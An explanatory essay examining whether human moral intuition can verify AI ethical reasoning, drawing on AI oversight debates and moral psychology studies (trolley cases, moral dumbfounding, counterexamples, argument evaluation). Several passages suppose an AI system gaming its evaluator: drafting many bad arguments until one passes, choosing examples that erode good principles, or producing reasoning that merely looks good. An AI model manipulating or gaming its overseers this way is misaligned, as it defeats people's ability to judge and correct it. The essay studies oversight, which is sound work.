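# Can people use moral intuition to check ethical reasoning they could not have produced?

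## What does it mean to check moral reasoning one could not have produced?

The generator–verifier gap is the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and checking one. Many plans for supervising capable AI systems assume that the gap is wide, so that people can judge work they could not have done themselves. In ethics, people might do this using moral intuition, a sense that some act is right or wrong that doesn't rest on a theory. If intuition lets them recognize a sound moral argument or conclusion they could never have worked out, they have a way to supervise AI systems that reason about ethics better than they do. If it doesn't, they may approve reasoning that merely reads well, and in ethics there is no later experiment to correct the mistake.

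Checking a solution can be much easier than finding one, as sudoku shows. The solver fills in a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. A hard puzzle can take an hour. To check the finished grid, someone needs only to go through those 27 groups of nine cells and confirm that the printed digits haven't been changed. This takes a few minutes and requires no talent for sudoku or knowledge of how the solver did it. As grids get larger, the time needed to check a solution grows modestly, but the time needed to find one grows explosively in the worst case with every known method. Most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this, though the conjecture behind that belief (P ≠ NP) remains unproved.

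In mathematics, people can now check answers that no person had found. Lean is a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a small program can check every step against the rules of logic, and AI systems can write proofs in it. Suppose an AI system writes a Lean proof of a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades. A mathematician who could never have found the proof can run the checker and know that the theorem holds. She still has to make sure that the statement in Lean is the conjecture she had in mind, but that takes much less time than following the proof.

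In both cases the two sides agree in advance on what counts as correct, and a mechanical procedure applies that standard. Ethics has neither an agreed standard nor a mechanical way to apply one, so any gap in difficulty between producing moral reasoning and checking it must be the looser kind that people rely on when they judge an employee or a research paper.

### Why AI supervision depends on the gap

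AI developers already rely on the looser kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and mark the better one, so nobody has to write the ideal answer. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices, then adjusts the original model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Jan Leike wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, used about 50,000 comparisons.

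Leike was then working at OpenAI on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. One of his five reasons for optimism was that checking is easier than producing. If so, researchers can leave most alignment research to AI systems and spend their own time evaluating it. They can also have an AI assistant help a human judge find flaws, so that the judge can score harder work, and then use those scores to train a more capable system.

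He drew his evidence from many fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and buyers can compare smartphones they could not build. His example closest to moral philosophy is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

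Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), thought 77% agreement was poor. When two committees disagree, one of them is wrong, so more than a tenth of the decisions must be mistakes even if every agreement is correct. He also objected to the comparison of hours, because authors spend most of theirs on chores unrelated to having the idea. Some agreement is also due to chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Committees that share a prejudice will also agree when both are wrong. Peer review does pick up some signal, but it is far less reliable than checking a completed sudoku.

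Leike listed exceptions himself. Without laboratory equipment, buyers of nutritional supplements cannot tell whether the pills contain what the label lists, and poor products often flood the market. He warned that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. He also left open how much easier checking is when the evaluator gets no feedback from the world, as when a reviewer must judge code without running it.

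The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), compares ethics with forecasting. A judge who cannot wait to see whether a forecast comes true can at least grade old predictions. Moral arguments never get that kind of feedback. We can observe moral opinion converging, but this doesn't tell us whether the opinion is right.

### The moral version of the claim

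In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research group Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog claims that good philosophy, including moral philosophy, is easier to recognize than to produce. The post's example is Derek Parfit, the British philosopher whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) reshaped debates about personal identity and future generations. It is easier to know that Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level. Bentham's Bulldog bases a plan on this claim, in which each generation of AI systems grades the next, and acknowledges that it might fail.

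Most people who have read Parfit will accept the example, but it supports less than it seems to. Other philosophers have spent decades attacking, repairing and teaching his arguments, and today's readers usually know his reputation before they read him. Someone checking an unsigned argument from an AI system has none of that help. A reader can also think Parfit a superb philosopher and reject his conclusions, as many of his colleagues did.

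Another argument for the claim is that people can fairly easily tell whether a described situation would be good or bad, but find it much harder to bring a good one about. Anyone can see that a famine is terrible, but ending one takes money, transport and politics. Social reformers sometimes see correctly that a custom is unjust, then wrongly assume they can design a better one just as easily. The difference is real, but much of the difficulty in these examples is practical, while in moral philosophy the judgment itself is often the hard part. For example, a full description of both outcomes doesn't settle whether it is worse for 1,000 people to lose one year of life each or for 20 people to lose 50 years each.

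Carlsmith makes the claim part of a research programme. He wants developers to draw on the best human evaluations of philosophical reasoning, including reasoning that people could not have produced, and then to go further with AI help. He is less sure than Bentham's Bulldog that ethics has answers independent of human attitudes. He asks AI systems for the sort of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection.

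People have doubted these plans from the start. When Leike's post *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach* appeared in December 2022, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, asked him in the post's forum thread whether automating alignment research would mean automating philosophy too. Dai worried that AI systems might not become good enough at philosophy in time, or that they might lead people to conclusions that were wrong or that people would never have reached by themselves. Dai thought that humans readily accept bad philosophical ideas but somehow make progress over the long run, and that AI could worsen this tendency and disrupt the progress.

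Leike conceded that evaluation in philosophy is often much harder, adding, "I'm not sure that it's always easier than generation." He found it easier to imagine a charismatic AI-written manifesto that nobody could refute than an equally persuasive false claim about mathematics or data. But he expected that people would need to solve only a few new philosophical problems to prevent the worst outcomes, and he thought that questions about which beings have moral status could wait. Dai answered that even a few could be a big problem.

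At that time, AI systems wrote little philosophy worth checking. Bentham's Bulldog now ranks them above most undergraduates and somewhat below doctoral students, so evaluators have material worth checking.

Dai later restated the doubt in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) by comparing AI philosophy to AI-drawn hands. Image generators of the time drew hands with six fingers or two thumbs. Anyone could easily see the error, which gave developers quick, easy feedback, and the hands have since improved a great deal. Bad philosophy is not as easy to spot. One reader replied that people would easily notice an AI system's philosophical incompetence and would not willingly hand power to it. That reply assumes people have the ability in dispute. The reader partly conceded this, adding that if evaluation was the real obstacle, philosophy was only one instance of the general problem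 that training rewards whatever looks good to the judge. That seems right, but ethics is a difficult instance because the judge has little to go on besides how good the reasoning looks.

### Verdicts, principles and arguments

An evaluator is the person, or a model standing in for one, who accepts, rejects or scores a piece of moral reasoning. Two cases that philosophers have argued over for half a century illustrate what an evaluator has to work with. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. In the switch case, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the push case, a bystander on a footbridge can stop it only by pushing a large man into its path, which will kill him. Most people think it is permissible to turn the trolley but wrong to push the man, though each act kills one person to save five.

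Each of those reactions is a case verdict, an intuition about what is right or wrong in one described situation. A moral intuition is a moral judgment that seems right to a person who has not inferred it from a stated principle. Moral intuitions can also be general. For example, it seems right to nearly everyone that pointless agony is bad.

A moral principle is a general statement about what makes acts or outcomes right, wrong, better or worse. "Do whatever saves the most lives" is a principle, and it fits the common verdict on the switch but not the one on the push. The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas, fits both. Under the doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, if the good is large enough to justify it, but may not cause the same harm as a means to that end. One way to tell the cases apart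 is to ask whether the plan would still work if the person harmed were not there. Turning the trolley would save the five even if the side track were empty, but the bystander on the footbridge could save nobody without the large man, because the plan works only by using him.

The doctrine of double effect supports an argument against pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five people: it is wrong to kill one person as a means of saving others, pushing the man kills him as a means of saving the five, and therefore pushing him is wrong. Most people reach this conclusion in seconds without having heard of the doctrine. Someone who would never have invented double effect can still test it against verdicts she already has, and this is the main reason to expect a generator–verifier gap in ethics, where checking reasoning is easier than producing it. When a verdict and a principle conflict,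 we have to revise one of them. Philosophers call the state in which the two fit, after revision on both sides, reflective equilibrium.

### An hour with ten pages

Suppose a transplant authority asks an AI system how to allocate donor kidneys. The system recommends offering each kidney to the matching patient who can expect to gain the most years of life from it, and using time on the waiting list only to break near-ties. It supports this rule with a ten-page argument containing survival statistics, the principle that a year of life counts the same whoever lives it, and replies to objections. The evaluator, a member of the authority's ethics panel, has an hour to check the argument, which she could not have written herself.

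She might check only the conclusion, and for that she hardly needs the argument. She applies the rule to patients and finds that a kidney goes to a 30-year-old who joined the list last month instead of a 67-year-old who has waited six years. If that strikes her as badly unfair, she has some evidence against the rule.

Checking the steps is slower. She asks whether page four follows from page three, whether the statistics support the claims based on them, and whether she accepts the premise about years of life. Testing whether a step follows is a little like checking a proof in Lean, but testing a moral premise isn't, and a valid argument can still reach a false conclusion if a premise is false. A longer argument is also more likely to contain an error she missed. If it has 40 steps, and each has an independent 99% chance of being sound after she has checked it, the chance that all of them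 are sound is about two in three.

Or she can judge the reasoning as a whole, by checking whether it answers the serious objections, draws the distinctions that matter and makes confident claims only where the arguments support them. The Parfit example concerns this kind of judgment. Bentham's Bulldog wants evaluators to grade philosophical skill rather than agreement with their own views, but to count a sufficiently absurd conclusion as evidence that the reasoning went wrong. This policy keeps evaluators from simply rewarding their own opinions, but it also means that a brilliant advocate for a bad rule will score well.

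Whatever she checks, she can pass bad reasoning (false acceptance) or fail good reasoning (false rejection). If the fluent prose hides an unfair rule and she approves it, patients lose kidneys they should have had, and a developer who trains on her approval will get more arguments like it. If the rule is better than current practice and she rejects it because it feels cold, people die whom it would have saved. She could avoid false acceptance by rejecting everything, so a low rate of one error means little without the rate of the other.

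Her error rate on ordinary arguments may also be a poor guide to how well she would do against a capable system. In a reply to Carlsmith, Dai doubted that human evaluations are safe under superhuman optimization. Suppose, for example, that the person checking wrongly accepts 5% of bad arguments. If a system drafts 100 bad arguments and can predict her reactions, it will almost always find at least one she would accept.

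### Five conditions

To check the rule in an hour, she first needs access, meaning she can judge the rule, or the cases it produces, without a theory of fair allocation. If she had to build that theory first, checking the rule would be as hard as producing it.

Her verdict must also bear on the reasoning she is checking (the coverage condition). Her reaction to the 67-year-old is relevant to how the rule treats age and waiting, but not to the survival statistics, and she may have no reaction at all to an abstract premise on page seven. Coverage probably shrinks as reasoning moves away from ordinary life, even though people would most want help with that kind of reasoning. Carlsmith's example is a superintelligent system deciding whether some very complicated way of dealing with people counts as manipulation. The system might be unable to explain the situation to a human, and how it phrased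 the question might determine the answer it got.

That possibility also threatens stability. A verdict is stable if irrelevant changes do not alter it. If the evaluator approves the rule when a summary gives the number of patients it saves, but rejects it when the summary instead gives the number who die, her approval depends on the wording as much as on the rule.

A verdict can be stable and still be wrong, so it must also be accurate. A confident eighteenth-century defender of slavery, for example, would have passed a test of stability. An accurate verdict matches what is right or, on a view like Carlsmith's, what people would endorse on reflection. Both standards are independent of the verdict, and nobody can look up the right answer.

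The remaining condition is that checking must take less work than doing the deliberation. The evaluator could read rival arguments, talk to patients on dialysis, reword every case and come back to the question next week. Each precaution might make her verdict steadier or more accurate, but each takes time, and if she takes all of them she may do as much work as a drafting committee to check ten pages.

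## How can someone judge a case without knowing the rule behind the judgment?

An evaluator has access when she can judge a case without a theory of what makes it right or wrong. People do something similar with grammar. English speakers accept "She gave the museum a painting" but balk at "She donated the museum a painting", and few can explain why. Linguists attribute the difference partly to the Latin origin of "donate", which most speakers have never considered.

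The American philosopher John Rawls compared our sense of justice to a native speaker's sense of grammar in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He noted that linguists need theories that go far beyond the rules speakers can recite to describe what speakers can do, and he expected the same to be true of our sense of justice. The legal scholar John Mikhail later developed the remark into a theory of "moral grammar". He looked for unconscious rules that would explain people's judgments about unfamiliar cases, including the trolley cases.

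If the comparison between moral and grammatical intuition holds, it supports a generator–verifier gap in ethics, meaning that people can check ethical reasoning they could not have produced. Linguists have worked for generations on the rules of English and haven't finished, but any speaker can refute a bad rule. Suppose a linguist proposes that every verb of giving lets the speaker put the recipient first, as in "She gave the museum a painting." A ten-year-old can hear that "She donated the museum a painting" sounds wrong, which shows that the rule is false.

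The comparison with grammar fails on what makes a judgment correct. Native speakers' agreement partly determines what is grammatical, because a language is whatever its speakers share. The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected to Rawls that morality doesn't work this way, since people can all condemn something that isn't wrong. Two dialects of English can also differ without either being mistaken, but most of us think a society that accepted slavery was mistaken about it.

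Mikhail replied that linguists don't simply tally speakers' reactions either, because they distinguish what speakers know from how they happen to respond. For example, "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" sounds like nonsense, but it follows the same pattern as "The rat the cat bit died", so linguists usually call it grammatical and attribute the confusion to the limits of the listener's memory. Mikhail is right about linguistics, but when linguists overrule a speaker's reaction, they appeal to rules the speaker already has in her head. An evaluator who corrected her slips in the same way would learn what her own moral sense implies, but not whether that sense is right.

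Rawls also expected people to revise some moral judgments once they saw the principles behind them, whereas a linguistics course rarely changes anyone's sense of which sentences sound right.

Some supporters of the comparison also hold that people are born with a moral faculty, as they may be with one for language. Prinz (2007), in *Is morality innate*, finds the evidence for this unpersuasive. Cushman and Greene (2011) report that some characteristic patterns of moral judgment appear by early childhood, which fits an inborn faculty but also fits early learning. People can use moral intuition whether it is inborn or learned. A chess player who learned to see at a glance that a position is lost can use that skill as well as if she had been born with it.

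### How often people can state the principle they follow

If moral judgment resembles grammar, people's verdicts should sometimes follow principles that they cannot state. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested this with three principles:

- **Action:** causing harm by acting is worse than causing the same harm by failing to act.
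- **Intention:** harm intended as a means to a goal is worse than the same harm foreseen as a side effect. This is the core of the doctrine of double effect.
- **Contact:** causing harm by touching the victim is worse than causing the same harm without touching him.

The researchers wrote pairs of stories that differed in only one of these respects. In one story, Evan can save five people from a runaway boxcar by pulling a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into its path, where his body will slow it. In the other, Dennis can save the five by pulling a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track, but the lever also drops a man onto that track. Both actions save five people and kill one, but only Evan needs the man's body to slow the boxcar.

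On a website, 332 people rated each act on a seven-point scale from forbidden to obligatory. The acts were in 18 pairs, six for each principle. In every pair, the average ratings differed in the direction the principle predicted, and the difference was statistically significant in 17 of them.

The researchers then showed people some of the pairs of stories they had rated, side by side, and asked why they had rated one act as worse. They counted any real difference between the stories as a sufficient justification if it could account for the person's ratings, whether or not it was the principle under test.

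| Principle | Gave a sufficient justification | Unsure how to justify the ratings | Denied any moral difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Contact | 60% | 4% | 13% |
| Intention | 32% | 22% | 17% |

People could usually explain why they thought acting was worse than failing to act. But fewer than a third of their explanations accounted for their judgments about intention, even though a quarter of the participants had studied some moral philosophy. Some participants said they must have clicked the wrong button, and others assumed facts that the stories ruled out.

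These numbers probably overstate how often people follow a principle they can't put into words. In five of the six intention pairs, the average ratings differed by half a point or less. Cushman and colleagues asked for explanations only when someone's ratings fitted the principle, and some ratings must have fitted by chance. For example, someone might have rated Evan's act one point lower because her attention wandered, and so had no principle to explain. But when the researchers allowed for the size of the difference in each pair, people still found intention much harder to explain than action.

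*A dissociation between moral judgments and justifications* (Hauser et al., 2007), a large web study of the doctrine of double effect, found that people's verdicts fitted the doctrine and varied little with age, sex, education or religion. So a person can apply the doctrine without being able to state it.

### Do people condemn things for no reason?

People can have a reason for a judgment without being able to state it. In the 1990s the psychologist Jonathan Haidt began to argue that moral judgments often come from quick feelings, with reasons added afterwards. His best-known evidence uses a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once while travelling in France. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards.

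In *Moral dumbfounding*, Haidt, Björklund and Murphy (2000) read the story to about 30 students at the University of Virginia and argued with those who condemned the act. The interviewer answered objections about birth defects by pointing to the contraception, and objections about emotional damage by saying that nobody had been harmed. The share of students who said that what the siblings did was OK rose from 20% at the start to 32% by the end. Many of the rest gave up their reasons but kept their verdict, saying they just knew it was wrong, a response Haidt called moral dumbfounding.

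The result became famous, but McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Just wrong?* that it rested for almost two decades on that one small study, which was never peer reviewed. The result is also a problem for anyone who wants to use verdicts to check reasoning. If an evaluator's verdict stays the same even when the reasons for it are refuted, she may only be reporting that something disgusts her.

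Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had reasons all along, which the interviewer had talked them out of mentioning. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story was, from 0 to 100. The claim that sex would not damage the siblings' relationship averaged 25, and the claim that it would have no bad consequences averaged 20.

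They then repeated the interview with 28 students, of whom 21 condemned the act. None of the 19 who heard the counterarguments changed their minds, and 15 of the 21 agreed at some point that they had no strong reason but felt it was wrong. By Haidt's standard they were dumbfounded. Yet still none of the 21 believed the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer asked about the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressed to drop their reasons or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur.

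In a third study, 53 students filled in surveys several weeks apart. Royzman and colleagues counted a student as lacking reasons only if she believed both that the siblings had done no harm and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only when it harms someone. Fourteen students met both conditions, and only four of them had condemned the act. After follow-up interviews, only one of the 53 students still counted as dumbfounded. Of the other three who had condemned the act, one withdrew the verdict, another gave up the principle about harm, and the third said he had been reporting society's view and not his own.

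This count is probably too low. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or rationalizations*, objected that the interviewers had pressured the remaining students to be consistent, much as Haidt's interviewers had pressured theirs to give up their reasons. They also argued that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that a verdict is based on it. Someone who turns down a swim because it is too much effort may agree that the beach will be crowded, even though that isn't why he refused.

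The researchers ran their own test online with 502 people, of whom 88 chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". They then excluded anyone whose verdict they could credit to a reason the person had both stated unprompted and agreed with when asked directly. A reason about harm counted only if the person also applied it elsewhere, for example by condemning boxing and rugby. After these exclusions, 69 people (14% of the whole sample) still counted as dumbfounded. The boxing test seems too strict, because someone can consistently think it wrong to risk wrecking a family but fine to risk a broken nose.

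Perhaps one person in ten keeps a verdict on this story without being able to find a reason for it, while most people who condemn the siblings can give a reason if the interviewer lets them. Both groups have access, since they reached a verdict without a theory. Royzman's results suggest a different danger for an evaluator. The students were told that nobody would be harmed, but they judged the story as if somebody would be. Similarly, if an AI system's argument relies on an assumption that the evaluator doesn't believe, she may be judging a different case from the one the argument discusses.

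### Refuting a principle with one case

Philosophers use case verdicts mostly to attack principles. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made one such case famous, about a transplant surgeon. The refutation has four steps:

1. **A universal principle.** In every situation, the right act is the one that saves the most lives.
2. **A case it covers.** Five patients will die unless they get new organs. A healthy man whose organs match all five is in the hospital for a check-up, and a surgeon can save the five only by killing him and taking his organs.
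3. **What the principle implies.** Killing the man saves the most lives, so the surgeon ought to do it.
4. **A confident contrary verdict.** The surgeon must not do it.

The last two steps contradict each other, so someone who is surer of her verdict than of the principle should reject the principle, at least in this form. She doesn't need to be able to explain her verdict, just as the speaker didn't need to explain why she rejected "donated the museum a painting".

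Checking a universal principle against cases is easier than producing one. Whoever proposes the principle has to get every case right, including ones that nobody has described yet, while the checker needs to find only one that comes out wrong. But a principle that gives the right answer in 1,000 cases may still fail in the next one, so case verdicts can refute a universal principle but can't prove it.

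Defenders of the principle have two main replies. The first is to deny that it has the awful implication. If surgeons killed healthy visitors, people would stay away from hospitals and more of them would die, so perhaps saving the most lives requires leaving the man alone. Critics usually answer by adding that nobody will ever find out. The principle then implies killing him again, but readers may not believe that the killing would stay secret, just as Royzman's students didn't believe that Julie and Mark would be fine.

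The other reply is to keep the principle and give up the verdict. Lerner and Leslie (2013) describe philosophers who hold that some general principles are self-evident and that verdicts on particular cases are not. These philosophers think a self-evident principle can outweigh a conflicting verdict. A counterexample therefore persuades only someone who trusts the verdict more than the principle.

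The evaluator from the ethics panel can use the same method on the kidney rule, which offers each kidney to the matching patient who would gain the most years of life. Suppose a 60-year-old woman gave a kidney to a stranger 20 years ago, and her remaining kidney has now failed. A transplant would give her 11 more years. A 35-year-old man who has never donated anything would gain 22 years from the same kidney, so under the rule he gets it. If the evaluator is confident that the woman should come first, the rule is wrong about at least one case.

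Her next step should depend on the AI system's claim about the rule. If the claim was that the rule is fair in every case, she has refuted it. If the claim was only that the rule would work better than current practice, one bad result isn't enough to refute it, because every workable rule will produce some. She could ask for an exception for former donors and keep the rest of the rule.

She also hasn't tested the premise that a year of life counts the same whoever lives it. Someone can accept that premise and still think the woman's gift earned her a place at the front. To test the premise, the evaluator needs a case in which nobody has earned anything, such as a choice between giving one more year to a 20-year-old or to a 90-year-old. If she is sure the 20-year-old should have it simply because he has lived less, she has a counterexample to the premise. If she has no preference, this case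 gives her no reason to reject it.

### What one counterexample does to people's beliefs

Philosophers are trained to drop a principle when a counterexample refutes it, but other people might keep both the principle and their verdict on the counterexample. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) tested this with the transplant case in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*. They hid the case among unrelated stories, then asked people how far they agreed that in matters of life and death one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". A control group answered the same question without reading the case.

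People who had read the transplant case agreed less with the principle, by about 0.8 standard deviations. When they answered again roughly six hours later, among new distractions, the difference was still about 0.6. Of the 195 people who started this experiment, only 67 came back for the second part, but their first answers didn't differ reliably from those of the people who dropped out.

People might have lowered their ratings only to look consistent. So in a second experiment, some participants read the case in the morning and weren't asked about the principle until the evening. They still agreed with it less than the control group did. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person from the control group would agree more strongly about 67% of the time.

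This is encouraging for the counterexample method, because people adjusted a general belief to fit a verdict without being told to. But they may have changed their minds less than it appears. As Horne and colleagues acknowledge, some readers might not have taken "whatever means necessary" to include killing an innocent person. For those readers, the surgeon case may only have clarified what the sentence meant. That would still help an evaluator, because many bad principles sound fine until someone spells out what they permit.

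The experiment also can't show whether people ended up closer to the truth. The same method would presumably lower people's confidence in a good principle if someone found a vivid case in which following it felt terrible. An AI system that chose the evaluator's examples could make her doubt principles she should keep.

### Missing cases, silent intuitions and hidden features

Counterexamples work only if someone thinks of them. Suppose the kidney rule gives unfair results for one patient in 100, and the evaluator tries it on 20 patients chosen at random. She has about an 82% chance of seeing no unfair results. She can do better by searching for cases where the rule is likely to fail, but this takes some of the imagination she hoped to leave to the AI system. She might never think of the former donor. She might also miss that people from poor districts tend to die younger, so a rule based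 on expected years of life could keep sending kidneys to richer people.

Often the evaluator will have no verdict. She may be sure that six years on the waiting list should outweigh one extra month of life, and that one week on the list should not outweigh ten extra years. But the authority has to decide how many months of waiting are worth a year of life, and she probably can't tell by intuition whether the answer is 6 or 16. Speakers are also unsure whether some sentences are grammatical, and linguists can let their best theory of the clear cases decide the unclear ones. If the evaluator does the same, she accepts the AI system's principle in the cases where she cannot check it.

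Even a clear verdict may depend on something the person judging would reject as a reason. In the study by Cushman and colleagues, people judged harm worse when it involved touching the victim, and some were embarrassed to learn this. One participant felt "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing". A principle that permits killing someone by pulling a lever but forbids the same killing by hand would fit these verdicts, but that fit gives us little reason to accept the principle.

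The verdicts behind double effect may have a similar problem. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between acting and failing to act, and between means and side effects, also affect how people think about nonmoral events. Their evidence suggests that the distinctions in moral verdicts come from this more general way of thinking. This weakens the idea that people draw them because they have noticed something about right and wrong. The distinctions can still be morally relevant, since we need ordinary ideas about cause and intention to judge anyone.

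The participant who felt fooled noticed the problem only because the researchers had put two nearly identical stories next to each other. An evaluator who reads about a 67-year-old man being passed over for a kidney in favor of a younger man has no second version to compare. She may object because the older man has waited six years, or because she has pictured his face and not the younger man's. To find out which, she would have to change only one of those details and judge the case again.

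## Are people better at judging moral arguments than at making them?

The evaluator from the ethics panel can tell from her judgments about particular cases that the kidney rule treats some patients badly. But most of the ten pages she has to check consist of premises, inferences and replies to objections. Her intuitions help her check those only if she can tell good arguments from bad ones even when she could not have written them herself.

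The best-known reason to think people can check ethical reasoning they could not have produced comes from the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), they argue that reasoning evolved for persuading other people and for deciding when to let other people persuade us. They call this the argumentative theory of reasoning, and use it to explain why people fail simple logic problems and mostly look for reasons to believe what they already believe, even though reasoning is supposed to help them think better.

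A listener would often be misled if she believed everyone, but she would miss a lot if she believed only people she already trusted. With an argument, a speaker can start from things she already accepts and show that it would be inconsistent to accept them and reject his conclusion. She can check that herself, even if she doesn't trust him.

On this theory, speakers and listeners need different standards. The speaker can open with a fairly weak argument, because the listener will object if it fails and he can then offer a better one. The listener has to be strict enough to avoid being fooled but still accept good arguments, or she would never learn anything from people she doubts. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect people to be lax about their own arguments and strict about other people's. If they are right, arguing has a generator–verifier gap that comes from how human minds work.

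They also think that judging an argument ultimately depends on intuition. Most people find "I think, therefore I am" convincing as soon as they hear it, though philosophers still dispute what makes it a good argument. A reader can feel that a conclusion follows without knowing why, much as a speaker can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical.

An evaluator often can't tell whether an AI system is trying to help her or just to get her to accept its argument, but this might matter less than it seems. Mercier and Sperber (2019) report an experiment in which people read equally strong arguments from sources they highly trusted or highly distrusted, and the source didn't seem to affect how they evaluated the arguments. Mercier and Sperber do expect trust to affect how hard a reader works to understand an argument.

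### Rejecting one's own argument

People might reject other people's arguments more often than their own simply because other people's arguments are worse. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) controlled for this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* by giving people their own arguments as if they were someone else's.

In the first experiment, 237 Americans solved five logic puzzles online. For each puzzle they picked one of five answers and explained their choice. A puzzle might say that a shop sells apples and none of them are organic, then ask what follows about the shop's fruit. The valid answer is that some of the fruit isn't organic. A tempting wrong answer is that none of the fruit is organic.

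Next, the participants saw all five puzzles again and could change their answers. Each puzzle came with a reminder of their own answer and with an answer and explanation that supposedly came from someone else. On one puzzle, the researchers gave each participant a false reminder of her answer and presented her real answer and explanation as someone else's. The false reminder gave the most common wrong answer if she had been right, and the right answer if she had been wrong.

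When Trouche and colleagues explained the trick afterwards, 53% of the participants said they had noticed it. The others, who believed they were judging a stranger's argument, rejected their own 56% of the time. They were fairly discriminating, rejecting 66% of their arguments for invalid answers and 41% of their arguments for valid ones.

A second experiment, with 174 people, added an earlier stage. Participants gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote a justification and could change the answer. Writing the justification did little to correct mistakes: people dropped 13% of their valid answers and 17% of their invalid ones. When their own argument was presented as a stranger's, participants who didn't notice rejected it 69% of the time if the answer was invalid and 43% of the time if it was valid.

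People judged the same arguments better when they thought someone else had written them, but they were still poor judges. In both experiments they accepted about a third of the bad arguments and rejected about two-fifths of the good ones. Their task was also easier than when they first solved the puzzle, because they were now choosing mainly between two answers, one of which was always valid, instead of five. Guessing between two answers would have been right half the time, and they were right 62% of the time in the first experiment and 64% in the second.

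The people who noticed the trick tended to be those who had solved the puzzle. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a Discover magazine article on the study, suggests that some participants kept in the analysis weren't paying much attention. A conscientious panel member might do better, but she would be reading ten pages instead of a few lines.

### Which moral answers can someone demonstrate?

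Someone who solves a logic puzzle can usually show the others why the answer is right. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin studied when this works in groups. Laughlin (1989), in *A theory of collective induction*, gives four conditions for a demonstrable answer, meaning one that people who failed to find it can recognize once someone shows it to them:

1. The group agrees on a system of concepts, such as arithmetic.
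2. The group has enough information to solve the problem within that system.
3. The members who can't find the answer know the system well enough to recognize it.
4. The members who have the answer have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

Laughlin placed problems on a scale from those with demonstrable answers to matters of judgment, such as evaluative and aesthetic questions, where a group can aim only for consensus.

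The kidney question falls well short of the condition that people share an agreed system of concepts. Everyone on the panel may want a fair rule, but one member thinks fairness means counting every year of life equally and another thinks it means respecting the queue, and they have no agreed way to settle the dispute. More information would help them predict how long each patient will live with a new kidney, but not decide how many extra years of life justify passing over someone who has waited six years.

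It is unclear whether the evaluator can recognize the right answer. If she reads the argument and feels that she now sees why the rule is fair, nobody can confirm that she does. An AI system has more time and patience than any colleague to demonstrate its answer, and it may be better at explaining. Those advantages would help it just as much in arguing for a wrong answer.

Some parts of the argument do meet Laughlin's conditions. Anyone on the panel can show the others that two of the system's claims contradict each other, or that the rule passes over the 67-year-old. The panel can check the argument's consistency and implications this way, but it still has to decide whether the implications are acceptable.

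One of Laughlin's experiments resembles the search for a moral principle. Groups of four tried to work out a hidden rule for playing cards, such as "two diamonds and two spades alternate", by playing cards and learning which ones fitted. As with a moral principle, one counterexample could refute a guess, but no number of fitting cards could prove it. Laughlin compared 20 simple models with the choices of 200 groups. In the model that fitted best, a group adopted the correct rule if at least two members proposed it, and otherwise tended to follow the majority, so one person who was right couldn't count on convincing the rest. Convincing others may be harder in ethics, because people can deny a moral verdict, whereas Laughlin's players couldn't deny that a card had broken the rule.

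People can sometimes recognize a better moral reason, at least on easy questions. Mercier and Sperber's chapter *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics* (2017) describes a study of nine-year-olds who heard about two boys. John opened a door and smashed six cups he couldn't have known were behind it. David broke one cup while climbing to take sweets his mother hadn't given him. Most of the children thought John was naughtier. But when children who disagreed talked it over in pairs, they were five times more likely to end up thinking David was naughtier.

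Mercier and Sperber chose this example because adults agree on the answer. They acknowledge that without a clear moral benchmark, nobody can easily test whether argument improves moral beliefs. Someone checking reasoning better than her own is in the same position as the children, except that nobody who already knows the answer can check her conclusion.

### Do good arguments change moral verdicts?

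Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tested whether people respond to the quality of a moral argument, using the story of the siblings Julie and Mark. Each participant read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. The strong argument was that people feel disgust at incest because inbreeding is bad for children, so the feeling is a poor guide when the couple use contraception. The weak argument was that the siblings' act adds to the amount of love in the world. Some participants judged the siblings immediately, and others had to think for two minutes first.

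The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only among people who had taken two minutes to think. The effect was small, and the experiment had only 142 participants, but it suggested a quick way to improve moral judgment.

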